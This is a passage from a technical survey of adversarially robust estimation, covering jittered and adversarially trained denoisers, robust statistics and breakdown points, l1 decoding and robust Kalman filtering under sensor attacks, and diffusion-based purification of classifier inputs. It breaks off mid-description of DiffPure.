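Estimation under bounded perturbations was a standard problem in numerical analysis long before adversarial examples. The theory of optimal recovery assumes that the signal lies in a known convex set K and that the observation error has norm at most ε. The goal is to find the estimator with the smallest worst-case error, without using probabilities.

Suppose the goal is one number that depends linearly on the signal, L(x), such as the average brightness of a region. The difficulty depends on how much L can differ between two plausible signals that are close together:

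$$\omega(\delta)=\max\big\{\,|L(x)-L(x')| \;:\; x,x'\in K,\ \lVert x-x'\rVert_2\le\delta\,\big\}.$$

This function is the modulus of continuity. If two signals are 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to their midpoint, producing the same observation. Any estimator must then be wrong by at least ω(2ε)/2 for one of them. An affine estimator achieves this bound.

In *Statistical Estimation and Optimal Recovery*, Donoho (1994) showed that the modulus of continuity also measures how hard it is to estimate L(x) under Gaussian noise. The affine estimator with the smallest worst-case risk over K under Gaussian noise has the same form as an optimal algorithm for bounded worst-case noise, provided the two noise levels are matched appropriately.

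For example, suppose an engineer wants the brightness at one point of a finely sampled scan line, and knows only that brightness can't change faster than a certain rate. Under Gaussian noise, the best affine rule averages the nearby readings with weights that fall linearly with distance. Under an ℓ2-bounded perturbation, the best rule has the same triangular weights, and the noise level or perturbation budget determines only the triangle's width.

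Donoho also showed that nonlinear estimators gain little here, since the best affine rule is within a few percent of the best rule of any kind for several measures of error. Foucart and Paouris (2023), in *Near-Optimal Estimation of Linear Functionals with Log-Concave Observation Errors*, state the guarantee as an error at most 1.23 times the best possible. They extend it, with a looser constant, to any log-concave noise, such as Laplace or uniform noise. Their measure of error also suits an adversary better, because it lets the worst signal depend on the noise, whereas Donoho fixes the signal before the noise is drawn. They add that no such guarantee is possible for some noise distributions.

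These results are about estimating one number when the signal is the worst in its class. They do not imply the subspace theorem, in which the signal is random and the denoiser estimates the whole signal. But they suggest that a denoiser built for stronger Gaussian noise might also be the right one for a bounded attack, which is exactly true for the subspace model.

### Jittering

Jittering means adding extra Gaussian noise w to each training observation while keeping the clean signal as the target. The network minimises

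$$J(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+n+w)-x\rVert_2^2.$$

The extra noise is present only during training. In use, the denoiser receives the ordinary observation.

In the subspace model, suppose the jitter has average energy W inside the subspace. It simply adds to the noise energy N, so the linear denoiser that minimises J projects and multiplies by S/(S + N + W). Setting this equal to the robust multiplier α and solving for W gives

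$$W=\frac{S}{\alpha}-S-N=\frac{\varepsilon^2N+\varepsilon\sqrt{SN}\sqrt{S+N-\varepsilon^2}}{S-\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the example, W = 1/0.681 − 1.16 = 0.308. Training with this much jitter produces the multiplier 0.681, which also minimises the robust risk, without the engineer having to compute an attack. The required jitter is W = 0.122 for a budget of 0.25 and 0.736 for a budget of 0.75, and it grows without limit as the budget approaches the signal's norm. Krainovic and colleagues confirmed the result by training one-layer linear networks both ways and obtaining identical robust risks.

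The jitter needs far more total energy than the attack it is meant to counter. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 puts all of its energy, 0.25, inside the subspace. Jitter spreads its energy evenly over all pixels, so if the subspace has 100 of 10,000 dimensions, putting an energy of 0.308 inside it requires 30.8 in total.

For Gaussian noise, jittering is the same as overstating the noise level. The sum n + w is Gaussian, so the function that minimises J is the MMSE denoiser for the combined variance, whatever the distribution of the signal. In the example, the combined noise has 1.71 times the true standard deviation. Many trained denoisers take the noise level as an input, so entering a higher value approximates a jittered denoiser without retraining.

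The signal of ±1 shows that training with Gaussian jitter can also be optimal for a nonlinear denoiser. Training with jitter of variance 0.0625 gives tanh(y/0.3125) = tanh(3.2y), the best robust denoiser for a budget of 0.2. No general theorem covers photographs, so only experiments can show whether Gaussian jitter prepares a network for the right perturbations.

### Jittered networks for photographs and scans

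Krainovic and colleagues trained U-nets to remove Gaussian noise from images, to undo a Gaussian blur as well as remove noise (deconvolution), and to reconstruct knee images from MRI scans with only a quarter of the usual measurements. The first two tasks used 34,000 colour crops of 128 × 128 pixels from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For each task, they compared ordinary training, jittering and adversarial training, which finds a damaging perturbation for every training input and trains the network to withstand it. They estimated the robust risks with projected gradient attacks, so the true risks may be higher.

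The jittered networks were as robust as the adversarially trained ones at denoising, and they had lower standard risks at larger budgets. The researchers chose the amount of jitter by trying many levels on validation images. The best levels fit the formula well when the researchers treated the photographs as filling 32,000 of the 49,152 available dimensions.

Jittering was least effective on deconvolution and MRI, the tasks where ordinary networks were most sensitive. It made the networks more robust, but adversarial training did better.

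A linear model suggests a reason. If the blur or the scanner records a component of the image at strength s, the best multiplier after jittering is

$$\frac{sS}{s^2S+N+W}.$$

Suppose S = 1 and N = 0.001. Without jitter, a component recorded at a tenth of its strength has a multiplier of 9.1, which an attacker can easily exploit. Jitter of W = 0.01 reduces it to 4.8, while the multiplier for a component recorded at full strength falls only from 0.999 to 0.989. This is the right kind of change, but the engineer can adjust only W, whereas the best robust reconstruction sets each multiplier according to where the attacker would use the perturbation budget. Jittering is optimal in this model when all components are recorded at equal strength.

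For unequal strengths, Krainovic and colleagues conjecture what the best robust reconstruction is but have not proved it. Adversarially trained linear networks reached essentially the risks the conjecture predicts. Jittering came close in these simulations, and its gap was small compared with the robust risk of ordinary training.

Earlier studies disagreed about jittering. Genzel and colleagues (2022) suggested that it can improve robustness, while Gandikota and colleagues (2022) found that a deblurring network trained with a constant level of jitter remained sensitive to attack. The second study used ℓ∞ perturbations, a fixed noise level and a task harder than denoising, any of which might explain the difference.

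Jittering also tends to make images smoother. The effect is slight at small budgets, but at large ones the loss of texture is visible, especially in deconvolution. Squared error doesn't measure how much this matters to a system that has to read small print.

An alternative is to penalise the network's sensitivity directly. For a small amount of jitter with variance σ_w² per pixel,

$$\mathbb{E}_w\lVert f(y+w)-x\rVert_2^2\approx\lVert f(y)-x\rVert_2^2+\sigma_w^2\lVert J(y)\rVert_F^2,$$

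where the last factor is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. Computing every entry would require one backward pass through the network for each output pixel. Krainovic and colleagues instead multiplied the transposed Jacobian by a random vector, whose squared result has the right average and needs a single pass. On greyscale photographs this penalty gave about the same robust risk as jittering and left more texture, but the standard risk was slightly higher.

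They also tried weight decay, which penalises large network parameters. It is equivalent to both other methods in the linear model, but in the U-nets it produced denoisers that were less robust and less accurate, so a result for the linear model may not carry over to a network.

*SGD Jittering* (2024) adds noise at each step of networks built from an iterative reconstruction algorithm. Its robustness theorem covers only random Gaussian perturbations of the measurements, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses their direction.

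### Adversarial training of denoisers

Adversarial training needs an attack that suits the task. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, Hanshu Yan and colleagues used a projected gradient attack. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm and required its mean over all pixels to be zero, because adding a constant only makes a picture lighter or darker. At each step, their algorithm subtracts the mean from the perturbation and then enforces the norm limit.

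The zero-mean rule makes sense when a person will look at the picture. But it also forbids the uniform change that did the most damage to the four-pixel wall, so a defender whose classifier depends on overall brightness should test without the rule.

Their training method combines two errors. If y′ is the attacked version of a noisy image y, the network minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+a}\lVert f(y)-x\rVert_2^2+\frac{a}{1+a}\lVert f(y)-f(y')\rVert_2^2.$$

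The first term rewards accuracy on ordinary noise, and the second keeps the output stable under attack. The weight a controls the balance. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large value would push the network toward returning the same picture for every input.

Yan and colleagues compared this hybrid with ordinary training and with training on attacked images alone. They used a blind DnCNN and 68 greyscale photographs. The total noise was at most 25 brightness levels per pixel (root mean square) in every column, so a larger perturbation came with weaker Gaussian noise. The scores are PSNR in decibels:

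| Training | No attack | Perturbation of 3 levels | 5 levels | 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.16 | 26.20 | 24.26 | 23.12 |
| Attacked images only | 29.05 | 27.02 | 25.51 | 24.34 |
| Hybrid | 28.88 | 27.48 | 26.40 | 25.32 |

Hybrid training raised the squared error on ordinary noise by about 7% but cut the error under a perturbation of 5 levels by 39%. This is a much better trade-off than in the subspace example, where standard risk rose by 27% and robust risk fell by 10%.

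One explanation is that ordinary training, which doesn't control a network's slopes, leaves it more sensitive than the true posterior mean. A network could then lose much of that sensitivity but little accuracy. Another is that the attack was too weak to expose all of the remaining sensitivity, since it used only five gradient steps.

Yan and colleagues found that hybrid training unexpectedly helped remove real camera noise. They trained networks only on clean photographs with artificial Gaussian noise and tested them on smartphone pictures from a standard collection. Ordinary training gave 27.20 dB and hybrid training gave 33.44 dB, close to the 33.50 dB of a network trained on real pairs of noisy and clean smartphone pictures. Camera noise is not quite Gaussian, and the attacks probably exposed the network to some of the patterns that Gaussian training data lacks.

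*Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance* (2025) objects to this kind of evidence because extra perturbations in training may resemble the supposedly unfamiliar noise in the test, which makes it hard to tell how well the network generalises. The paper uses "robust" to mean able to handle unfamiliar noise, with no attacker involved. The objection matters little to an engineer who wants cleaner smartphone pictures, but it weakens any claim that the network would cope equally well with some other kind of noise.

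### Contractive denoisers

Adversarial training prepares a network for the perturbations that one attack happens to find. A contractive network would limit the effect of every perturbation to its own size, so

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\le\big(\sqrt{R_0(f)}+\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

The bound is useful only if the standard risk is low too. Leaving the image untouched is contractive, but it removes no noise.

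Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, built a 30-layer network for this purpose. Each layer mixes the current estimate u with the observation y to give (1 − a)u + ay, where a is a learned number between 0 and 1. It then splits the result into coarse and fine detail with a wavelet transform and shrinks the fine-detail coefficients towards zero. Next, it applies a convolution, rescaled so that it can't increase the norm of its input. Finally, it divides the result by slightly more than 1 − a.

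On colour photographs with noise of 25 levels, this network scored 29.78 dB. The best earlier network with a contraction guarantee scored 27.54 dB, and rescaling every layer of a DnCNN gave less than 23 dB. Unconstrained networks did better, with 30.72 dB for DnCNN and 30.90 dB for Restormer, a large Transformer. On greyscale photographs of buildings, this network scored 2.4 dB below DnCNN, which means its squared error was about 75% higher.

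The claimed guarantee has a gap because its proof holds the observation y fixed, whereas an attacker changes y, which enters every layer. The proof compares two estimates u. Mixing with y multiplies their difference by 1 − a, the next two operations never increase it, and the final division brings the total factor to just below 1.

For example, suppose a = 0.5, the observation and the starting estimate are both a uniformly grey image y, and the convolutions leave their input unchanged. The wavelet step doesn't affect a uniform image, so the first layer returns almost y/0.5 = 2y, and the second almost (0.5 × 2y + 0.5y)/0.5 = 3y. After 30 layers the output is close to 31y, so the network would magnify the difference between two grey images about 31 times. These settings satisfy every condition in the proof. Training would never produce such a useless denoiser, but the conditions don't rule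 out milder amplification in a trained one.

The network behaves better in tests than the proof guarantees. When Shukla and Nair perturbed images along the gradient of the error, their network's output changed much less than the outputs of DnCNN and Restormer. Slight JPEG compression of the noisy input made Restormer's output visibly worse, but their network's output stayed stable. These results are evidence of low sensitivity, but they do not certify it.

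Even a valid certificate would be loose. A score of 29.78 dB corresponds to an error of about 8.3 levels per pixel. A perturbation of 5 levels could raise this error to at most 13.3 levels, which corresponds to 25.7 dB. On the same colour photographs, Yan and colleagues measured 27.44 dB for an ordinary DnCNN under a perturbation of 5 levels, and 28.02 dB after hybrid training. The comparison is rough because their Gaussian noise was weaker and their attack may have missed worse perturbations. It still shows that the performance guaranteed against all attacks can be well below the performance measured under the attacks researchers run.

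Contraction was more clearly useful in plug-and-play reconstruction, where Shukla and Nair tested several denoisers for removing severe blur from colour photographs. Their network scored 28.40 dB and DnCNN 27.11 dB, although DnCNN denoised better when each was applied once. In some of their tests, reconstructions with unconstrained networks diverged.

### Costs and effects compared

The experiments used different networks, images and attacks, so the figures below describe each method relative to the baseline in its own study:

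| Method | Cost | Under attack | Without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jittering | 3.0 GPU hours, the same as ordinary training | Equal to adversarial training on denoising, weaker on deconvolution and MRI | Smoother images at large budgets |
| Jacobian penalty | 4 times the training time per pass through the data and 1.4 times the memory of jittering | Similar to jittering on greyscale denoising | Slightly higher standard risk than jittering, with more texture |
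| Adversarial training with a three-step attack | 9.7 GPU hours, compared with 3.0 | The most robust on deconvolution and MRI | Higher standard risk than jittering on denoising at large budgets |
| Hybrid adversarial training | An extra one-step attack on each training image | 2.1 dB better than ordinary training at 5 levels | 0.3 dB worse |
| Contractive network | 176 milliseconds per image, compared with 5 for DnCNN and 502 for Restormer | Output moves less than for DnCNN or Restormer | 0.9 dB worse than DnCNN on colour images at noise level 25 |

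Adversarial training takes longer because every attack step requires another pass through the network. The contractive network has only 365,000 parameters, compared with Restormer's 26 million, but it processes a picture in overlapping patches. Using more overlap to blend the patches raises the processing time to almost six seconds.

For plain denoising, jittering is the sensible first choice because it adds almost no computation and matched adversarial training in the one direct comparison. Adversarial training is worth the extra computation when the system also has to undo a blur or reconstruct a scan. In either case, the jitter level or the perturbation budget used in training should be chosen by running attacks on validation images, because the formula for W needs the dimension of the signal's subspace, which nobody knows for photographs.

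## Recovering a signal when a few measurements are arbitrarily wrong

An attacker who controls a few sensors, pixels or time steps can make those readings arbitrarily wrong. Shrinkage gives no protection, because multiplying the error by a fixed factor such as 0.681 still leaves it arbitrarily large. The defender has to rely on the uncorrupted measurements without knowing which ones they are.

### The mean and the median of five readings

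Suppose five sensors measure the brightness of a wall as 96, 101, 103, 106 and 109. The mean and the median are both 103. If an attacker changes the last reading to 1,009, the mean rises to 283 but the median stays at 103. Larger false readings would raise the mean without limit. An attacker who controls one sensor can shift the median by at most 3, to 106, by replacing one of the three lowest readings with a large number.

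The median is less accurate when nobody attacks. Under Gaussian noise, the median of five readings has an error variance about 43% larger than the mean's. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes the compromise that Peter Huber proposed in 1964, which replaces the squared error with a different loss. In its best-known form, the loss is quadratic for small errors and grows only linearly beyond a cap k. The estimate θ then solves

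$$\sum_i \psi(y_i-\theta)=0,\qquad \psi(r)=\max(-k,\min(r,k)).$$

With a cap of 10 levels, the five readings give 103, the same as the mean, because none is more than 10 levels away. The table shows the highest estimate an attacker can reach:

| Estimator | No attack | One false reading | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 103 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Huber's estimator, cap of 10 | 103 | 107.3 | 112.7 | No limit |
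| Median | 103 | 106 | 109 | No limit |

Huber proved that his estimator has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, provided the outliers fall symmetrically around the true value. An attacker would put them all on one side, so the result doesn't apply, but the estimator's cap on each measurement's influence still limits the error they can cause.

### Breakdown point and Huber contamination

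The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move the estimate without limit. For five readings, it is 1/5 for the mean and 3/5 for the median. As the number of readings grows, these values approach 0 and 1/2. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that 1/2 is the best possible value for an equivariant estimator, such as one whose estimate rises by 10 when every reading rises by 10. Some definitions let the attacker add readings instead of replacing them, which gives the mean of N good readings a breakdown point of 1/(N + 1).

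*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) reports that estimators whose response to distant readings is capped but never falls reach a breakdown point of 1/2, while those that ignore distant readings by letting the response fall back towards zero generally have a breakdown point below 1/2.

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, ask what share of the data an attacker must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount, because an attacker rarely needs to move it to infinity. Suppose again that a model labels a wall dark when its brightness is below 110. To change the label in the example, the attacker must falsify one reading if the brightness is estimated with the mean, two with Huber's estimator and three with the median.

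The standard probability model for such data is Huber contamination. Each reading comes from the mixture

$$(1-\eta)\,P+\eta\,Q,$$

where P is the distribution of good readings, Q is any distribution the attacker likes, and η is the corrupted share. Chance decides which readings are false. In stronger models the attacker inspects the data first and then picks which readings to replace.

More data can't remove all of the error. If η is 10% and the attacker puts every false reading far above the others, the median of a very large Gaussian sample is still off by 0.14 standard deviations, or 1.4 levels in the wall example. For a mean with d components and n samples, the smallest achievable squared error is of the order of d/n or η², whichever is larger. Tukey's median, a generalisation of the median to several dimensions, achieves this rate but is NP-hard to compute when d is large.

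### Recovering the signal exactly with ℓ1 minimisation

Sensors often measure different combinations of several unknowns. Write y = Ax + e, where x holds the unknowns, A has more rows than columns, and e has only a few nonzero entries. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, estimate x by solving

$$\min_g \;\lVert y-Ag\rVert_1=\min_g\sum_i |y_i-(Ag)_i|.$$

One way to recover the signal is to choose the estimate that minimizes the sum of absolute errors across the measurements. When every sensor measures the same number, this estimate is the median. For linear measurements in general, it is the solution of a linear program, which a computer can find efficiently. Finding the estimate that disagrees with the fewest measurements is NP-hard in general.

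The ℓ1 solution can equal the true signal exactly, however large the errors are. To see when, let T be the set of corrupted measurements and move the guess from x to x + h. Each good measurement had no error before the move, so it adds |(Ah)ᵢ| to the sum. Each corrupted one can lower the sum by at most |(Ah)ᵢ|. The true signal is therefore the only solution if, for every nonzero h,

$$\sum_{i\in T}|(Ah)_i|<\sum_{i\notin T}|(Ah)_i|.$$

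So any change to the signal must alter the good measurements more, in total, than the corrupted ones.

Suppose five evenly spaced readings of the light on a wall lie on a straight line of unknown height and slope, because the light may increase steadily from left to right. The wall is actually evenly lit, and every reading should be 100. If the attacker changes the last reading to 300, least squares returns a line rising from 60 to 220, but ℓ1 minimisation returns exactly 100 everywhere. The condition holds whichever single reading is corrupted.

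By controlling two sensors, the attacker can make the readings 80, 100, 100, 100 and 120. The true line misses these by a total of 40, but a line rising from 80 to 120 misses them by only 20, so ℓ1 minimisation returns the false slope. The errors have the same pattern as a real change in the lighting. Searching for the fewest corrupted readings couldn't identify the true line either, because each line passes through three of the five readings.

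*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the general limit on how many attacked sensors can be corrected in a noiseless system. If θ is the largest number for which losing any θ sensors still leaves enough to determine the state, then k attacked sensors can be corrected exactly when k < (θ + 1)/2. Any two of the five readings determine the line, so θ is 3 and only one wrong reading can be corrected.

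Candes and Tao give a sufficient condition for ℓ1 minimisation to recover the signal. They multiply y by a matrix that removes every possible Ax, so only a combination of the errors remains. If every small group of that matrix's columns is close enough to orthogonal, no sparse set of errors can be mistaken for part of the signal. Random Gaussian matrices satisfy the condition, but with twice as many measurements as unknowns, the proof covers errors in only about 0.02% of the measurements, while ℓ1 minimisation succeeded in experiments with up to about 17%. With four times as many measurements as unknowns, the figures are 0.04% and 34%. The experiments tested only a sample of error patterns, so an attacker may find one that makes recovery fail below the 17% and 34% levels.

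Real sensors also have small errors in every reading. *Highly robust error correction by convex programming* adapts the linear program to this case. If the gross errors are few enough, the adapted program recovers the signal with an error within a constant factor of what could be achieved without them.

When an attacker controls some sensors over a period of time, Fawzi and colleagues look for the smallest set of attacked sensors consistent with the whole recording. They prove that if any method can correct q attacked sensors, this one can. But with 50 sensors there are more than ten billion sets of ten to check, so they also propose an ℓ1 version. They assume the attacked set stays fixed. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) drops that assumption without reducing the number of attacks that can be corrected, then removes ordinary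 noise with a Kalman filter.

### How one false reading enters a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter tracks a state that changes over time, such as a vehicle's position. The model is

$$x_t=Fx_{t-1}+w_t,\qquad y_t=Ax_t+n_t+e_t,$$

where F describes how the state evolves, w is random disturbance and e is zero except at attacked times. The filter predicts the next state from its last estimate and corrects the prediction using the new reading:

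$$\hat x_t=F\hat x_{t-1}+K_t\,\big(y_t-AF\hat x_{t-1}\big).$$

The term in brackets is the innovation, the difference between the reading and its predicted value, and the matrix K is the gain. An error e in the reading therefore shifts the estimate by K times e, which can be arbitrarily large. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) proves that one corrupted observation can have unbounded influence on the filter's posterior distribution.

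When a position takes a random step of variance 1 each second and is measured with noise of variance 1, the Kalman filter's gain settles at 0.618. A reading that is wrong by 1,000 then shifts the estimate by 618. Each good reading afterwards multiplies this error by 0.382, so seven good readings are needed to reduce it to the filter's usual error of about 0.8.

Yang and Boyd (2025), in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, cap the innovation, much as Huber capped the influence of each reading. With a cap of 3, one false reading moves the estimate by at most 1.9, but an attacker who controls ten readings in a row can still move it by about 19. The cap also slows the filter's response when the vehicle really does jump, so Yang and Boyd add a second iteration that also caps the influence of the filter's own prediction. Their filter takes about as much computation as the ordinary one. They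 choose the caps by testing them on past data and don't prove a bound on what an attacker can achieve.

### Kalman filtering with adversarial corruptions

Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, prove such a bound. In their model, the attacker controls each time step with probability η, for any η below 1/2. The attacker knows the whole trajectory and can coordinate the false readings, but can't choose which time steps to attack. They also assume that the engineer knows F and A, the noise is Gaussian, the state doesn't grow exponentially, and a run of good readings is enough to determine the state.

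Discarding implausibly large readings is not enough. After 10,000 steps, the random walk above is typically about 100 from its starting point, so a fixed limit on readings has to be at least that high. The attacker can then use errors of about 100 without exceeding that limit. Chen and colleagues show that the resulting excess error grows in proportion to the length of the recording. A simple truncated filter works for systems that always return towards zero.

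Their main algorithm estimates the trajectory, the noise and a label for each reading (1 for good, 0 for corrupted) all at once. It looks for the combination with the smallest error on the readings labelled good, subject to several constraints:

- The trajectory follows the known dynamics, and the noise is no larger than Gaussian noise plausibly gets.
- The share of readings labelled corrupted is at most slightly above η.
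- In every window of time steps, discarding the readings labelled corrupted loses only about a share η of the information about the state.

The last constraint is realistic because the attacks occur at random times and so are spread out. Trying every set of labels would take exponential time, so Chen and colleagues use a sum-of-squares relaxation. This is a convex program whose variables satisfy many of the same rules as averages over a real probability distribution on solutions.

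The proof shows that the squared error at least halves from one window to the next, apart from a noise term. If the good readings in a window barely reveal some component of the state, that component must shrink over the window, since otherwise later readings would have revealed it. Errors in the other components would make the estimate fit the good readings poorly, unless errors in the barely revealed components cancelled them.

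Chen and colleagues compare the result with a Kalman smoother, which uses the whole recording, that knows which readings are false. Their measure is the average misfit to the good readings and to the dynamics, scaled by the noise variances. The algorithm's excess over the smoother is, with high probability, at most

$$C\,\eta\log(1/\eta)\,\big(m+d\,r\log\log T\big)$$

plus a term that vanishes as the recording gets longer. Here m is the number of sensors, d the dimension of the state, r the ratio of disturbance variance to measurement noise variance, and T the number of time steps. The excess hardly depends on T, since log log T is only 2.6 for a million steps. The constant C depends on the system, so the formula doesn't give an engineer a usable error figure.

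The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. For 1,000 readings of a one-dimensional state, the program written out directly has about 4,000 unknowns and some ten trillion moments. The paper has no experiments. Chen and colleagues also give a version for live use, which computes a band around the likely trajectory, replaces readings that fall too far outside it, and runs an ordinary Kalman filter on the rest. This version still solves the large program at every step.

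An engineer who doesn't know F has to estimate it from data that may also be corrupted. *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) does this for a single recording in which the sensors measure the state directly. Each false state corrupts two equations, the one that predicts it and the one that uses it to predict the next state. The paper's error bound holds only if the attacker chooses which times to corrupt without seeing the data. If a fixed share of the states is false, some error remains however long the recording is.

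### When no estimator can succeed

As in optimal recovery, if an attacker can make two signals x and x′ produce the same data, any estimate must be wrong by at least half the distance between them for one of the two signals. Candes and Tao use this argument to show that no method can correct errors in half the measurements when there are twice as many measurements as unknowns. If A is the measurement matrix, the attacker can take half of the values from Ax and the other half from Ax′, which makes it impossible to tell which half is false.

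*Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) applies it to estimating a smooth curve on the interval from 0 to 1 from n noisy samples, of which the attacker controls q. The paper compares a curve that is zero everywhere with one that differs from it only on a stretch of length q/n, where it reaches a height of about q/n. The attacker can hide the difference by replacing the roughly q samples in that stretch. The squared error is therefore at least of order (q/n)² at the worst point, and at least of order (q/n)³ when averaged over the interval, because the curves differ on only a small part of it. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the samples, no estimator's worst-case error vanishes as n grows.

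Moradi and colleagues also show that an ordinary smoothing spline, which balances squared error against curvature, has an error that tends to zero whenever q/n does. If q grows no faster than n^0.4 (roughly 100 samples in 100,000), the attack doesn't slow the rate at which the average squared error falls. For larger q, their upper and lower bounds don't always match. The spline's robustness depends on limiting false values to the same range as the true curve, because the spline is linear in the data and a single unlimited value would ruin it. They justify the limit by arguing that a defender would easily spot anything larger.

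Sensors may also differ in how likely they are to be corrupted. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) assumes that the engineer knows each sample's corruption rate. Suppose a sensor gives a high reading either 40% or 60% of the time, and the engineer wants to know which. An attacker controls each reading with probability 1/6. If the true figure is 40%, the attacker can make every controlled reading high, which raises the overall share of high readings to 5/6 × 40% + 1/6 = 50%. If it is 60%, the attacker can make them all low, which reduces the share to 5/6 × 60% = 50%. An attacker can therefore make readings with this corruption rate or a higher one useless for telling the two cases apart, however many the engineer collects.

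For bounded data, Chaudhuri and colleagues show that the smallest possible squared error is, up to constant factors, proportional to

$$\min_t\left(\frac{1}{\text{number of samples with rate at most }t}+t^2\right).$$

Suppose an engineer has 100 samples with a corruption rate of 1% and 10,000 with a rate of 30%. Using only the first group gives an error of 0.0101, while using both gives 0.0901, so the engineer should discard the 10,000. For Gaussian data in d dimensions, the upper and lower bounds on the error still differ by a factor of √d.

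The same argument shows why Chen and colleagues needed to assume that attack times are random. If the attacker can choose which 10% of the time steps to corrupt, they can wait until the last 20% of the recording, invent a second random walk that starts from the true position, and replace a random half of the remaining readings with readings of the invented walk. The two walks are then equally plausible given the readings. In a recording of 10,000 steps, they typically end about 63 apart, so any estimate of the final position will be off by at least about 32 for one of them.

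An honest majority may not be necessary if attackers want their reports accepted. In *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) consider paid workers who report the result of a computation. The collector accepts the reports only if they are close together, and workers gain nothing from a rejection. Even one honest report then limits the error, because false reports must stay near it to be accepted. Attackers who don't mind rejection have no reason to keep their reports close to the honest one.

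### Which machine learning inputs fit this model

The model fits best when many independent sensors measure the same few quantities, as in a power grid or a vehicle with several position sensors, because the correct readings then contain enough information to replace the false ones. Whether attack times are more realistically modeled as random or as chosen by the attacker depends on the system. Interference may hit data packets more or less at random, but someone who has taken over a receiver can choose when to attack.

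A sticker on an object changes a small share of the pixels by a large amount. A 50 × 50 patch, for example, covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image. A median filter with 3 × 3 windows tolerates up to four false pixels in each window, so it removes scattered errors well. In the patch's interior, however, every pixel in the window is false. Pixels are also less redundant than five sensors on one wall, so those outside the patch give little information about what it covers. A sticker can also show something that plausibly belongs in the scene, which makes the errors resemble the signal. A defence may therefore fail to recover the image even when only a small percentage of pixels is corrupted.

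Pixel values also have a limited range, so one false pixel can't move an average far. In a 256 × 256 photograph of a wall with brightness 103 and noise of 10 levels, an attacker has to set about 4% of the pixels to 255 to raise the mean to 110, and about 26% to raise the median to 110. For images, these percentages are more informative than the breakdown point.

Small dense perturbations suit an attacker who edits a digital file and wants the change to go unnoticed. Robust estimators for sparse errors give little protection against them, since they alter every reading. Adding 8 levels to each of the five wall readings raises the median from 103 to 111 and changes the label, which two completely false readings couldn't do. Conversely, a Wasserstein ball around the nominal distribution doesn't cover unlimited errors, even in a tiny share of the data. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1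 State Estimator* (2018) allows both a disturbance of bounded norm and an unlimited attack on a few sensors, and defines an estimator as resilient if its worst-case error is finite. That rules out the plain mean, but a finite error can still be large enough to change a decision.

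## Cleaning an input before a classifier sees it

To protect an image classifier, an engineer can retrain it on attacked images, or leave it unchanged and clean its inputs. In the second approach, which researchers call purification, a denoiser cleans each input before a separately trained model classifies it.

Retraining protects mainly against the attacks used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites a classifier that classified 49% of images correctly under the ℓ∞ attacks it had trained on, but only 5% under attacks that bent the image slightly. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and the engineer has to repeat it for every classifier. A purifier can learn from clean images alone, and the same one can serve several classifiers. However, purification makes every input take longer to process, and the classifier has to work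 with reconstructions instead of originals.

### Early purifiers

Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained denoising autoencoders, networks that compress a corrupted input into a short code and rebuild the clean input from it, on pairs of attacked and clean images to minimise the squared error. The autoencoders removed much of the effect of existing attacks. But an autoencoder and a classifier together form a larger network that can itself be attacked, and these new attacks needed even smaller perturbations than attacks on the classifier alone.

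A denoised image can have low pixel error and still be misclassified, because whatever perturbation remains can keep its pattern. In the earlier linear model with 65,536 equal weights, suppose an attack changes each pixel by 8 levels. A denoiser that removes 90% of the attack's energy leaves about 2.5 levels per pixel. If the remaining changes keep their signs, they move the output 81 times as far as random noise of 8 levels typically would.

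Liao and colleagues (2018) found that a small perturbation left after denoising grows from layer to layer in a deep network. They therefore trained their high-level guided denoiser to minimise the difference between the classifier's internal responses to the denoised and clean images, instead of the difference in pixels. This targets the error that matters for classification, but the denoiser's training depends on a classifier and on the attacks in the training set.

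Two designs from the same year were again trained only on clean images. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a short random vector into a realistic image. Defense-GAN searches for the vector whose image has the smallest squared distance to the input, then classifies that image. PixelDefend uses a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and moves each pixel to its most probable value within a fixed distance of its original value.

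Neither objective includes the label, so the generated image closest to an attacked image of a cat may show a dog, especially if the generator has never learned to produce cats in that pose. Making an image more probable also doesn't necessarily make it more like the original. Nie and colleagues blame the weak results of earlier purifiers partly on such gaps in what GANs can generate, and on a lack of suitable randomness.

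### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure, the method Nie and colleagues proposed, uses a diffusion model trained on clean images. It first adds noise to the received image y, up to a chosen time t\* between 0 and 1:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;y+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;z,$$

where z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The factor α falls from 1 at time 0 to almost 0 at time 1, so a later t\* means a fainter image and more noise. For CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs with 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, Nie and colleagues mostly used t\* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule for this type of model, that amounts to noise of about 43 brightness levels per pixel relative to the image, more than five times an attack budget of 8 levels.

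The second stage runs the diffusion model backwards from t\* to 0 in small steps of length Δ:

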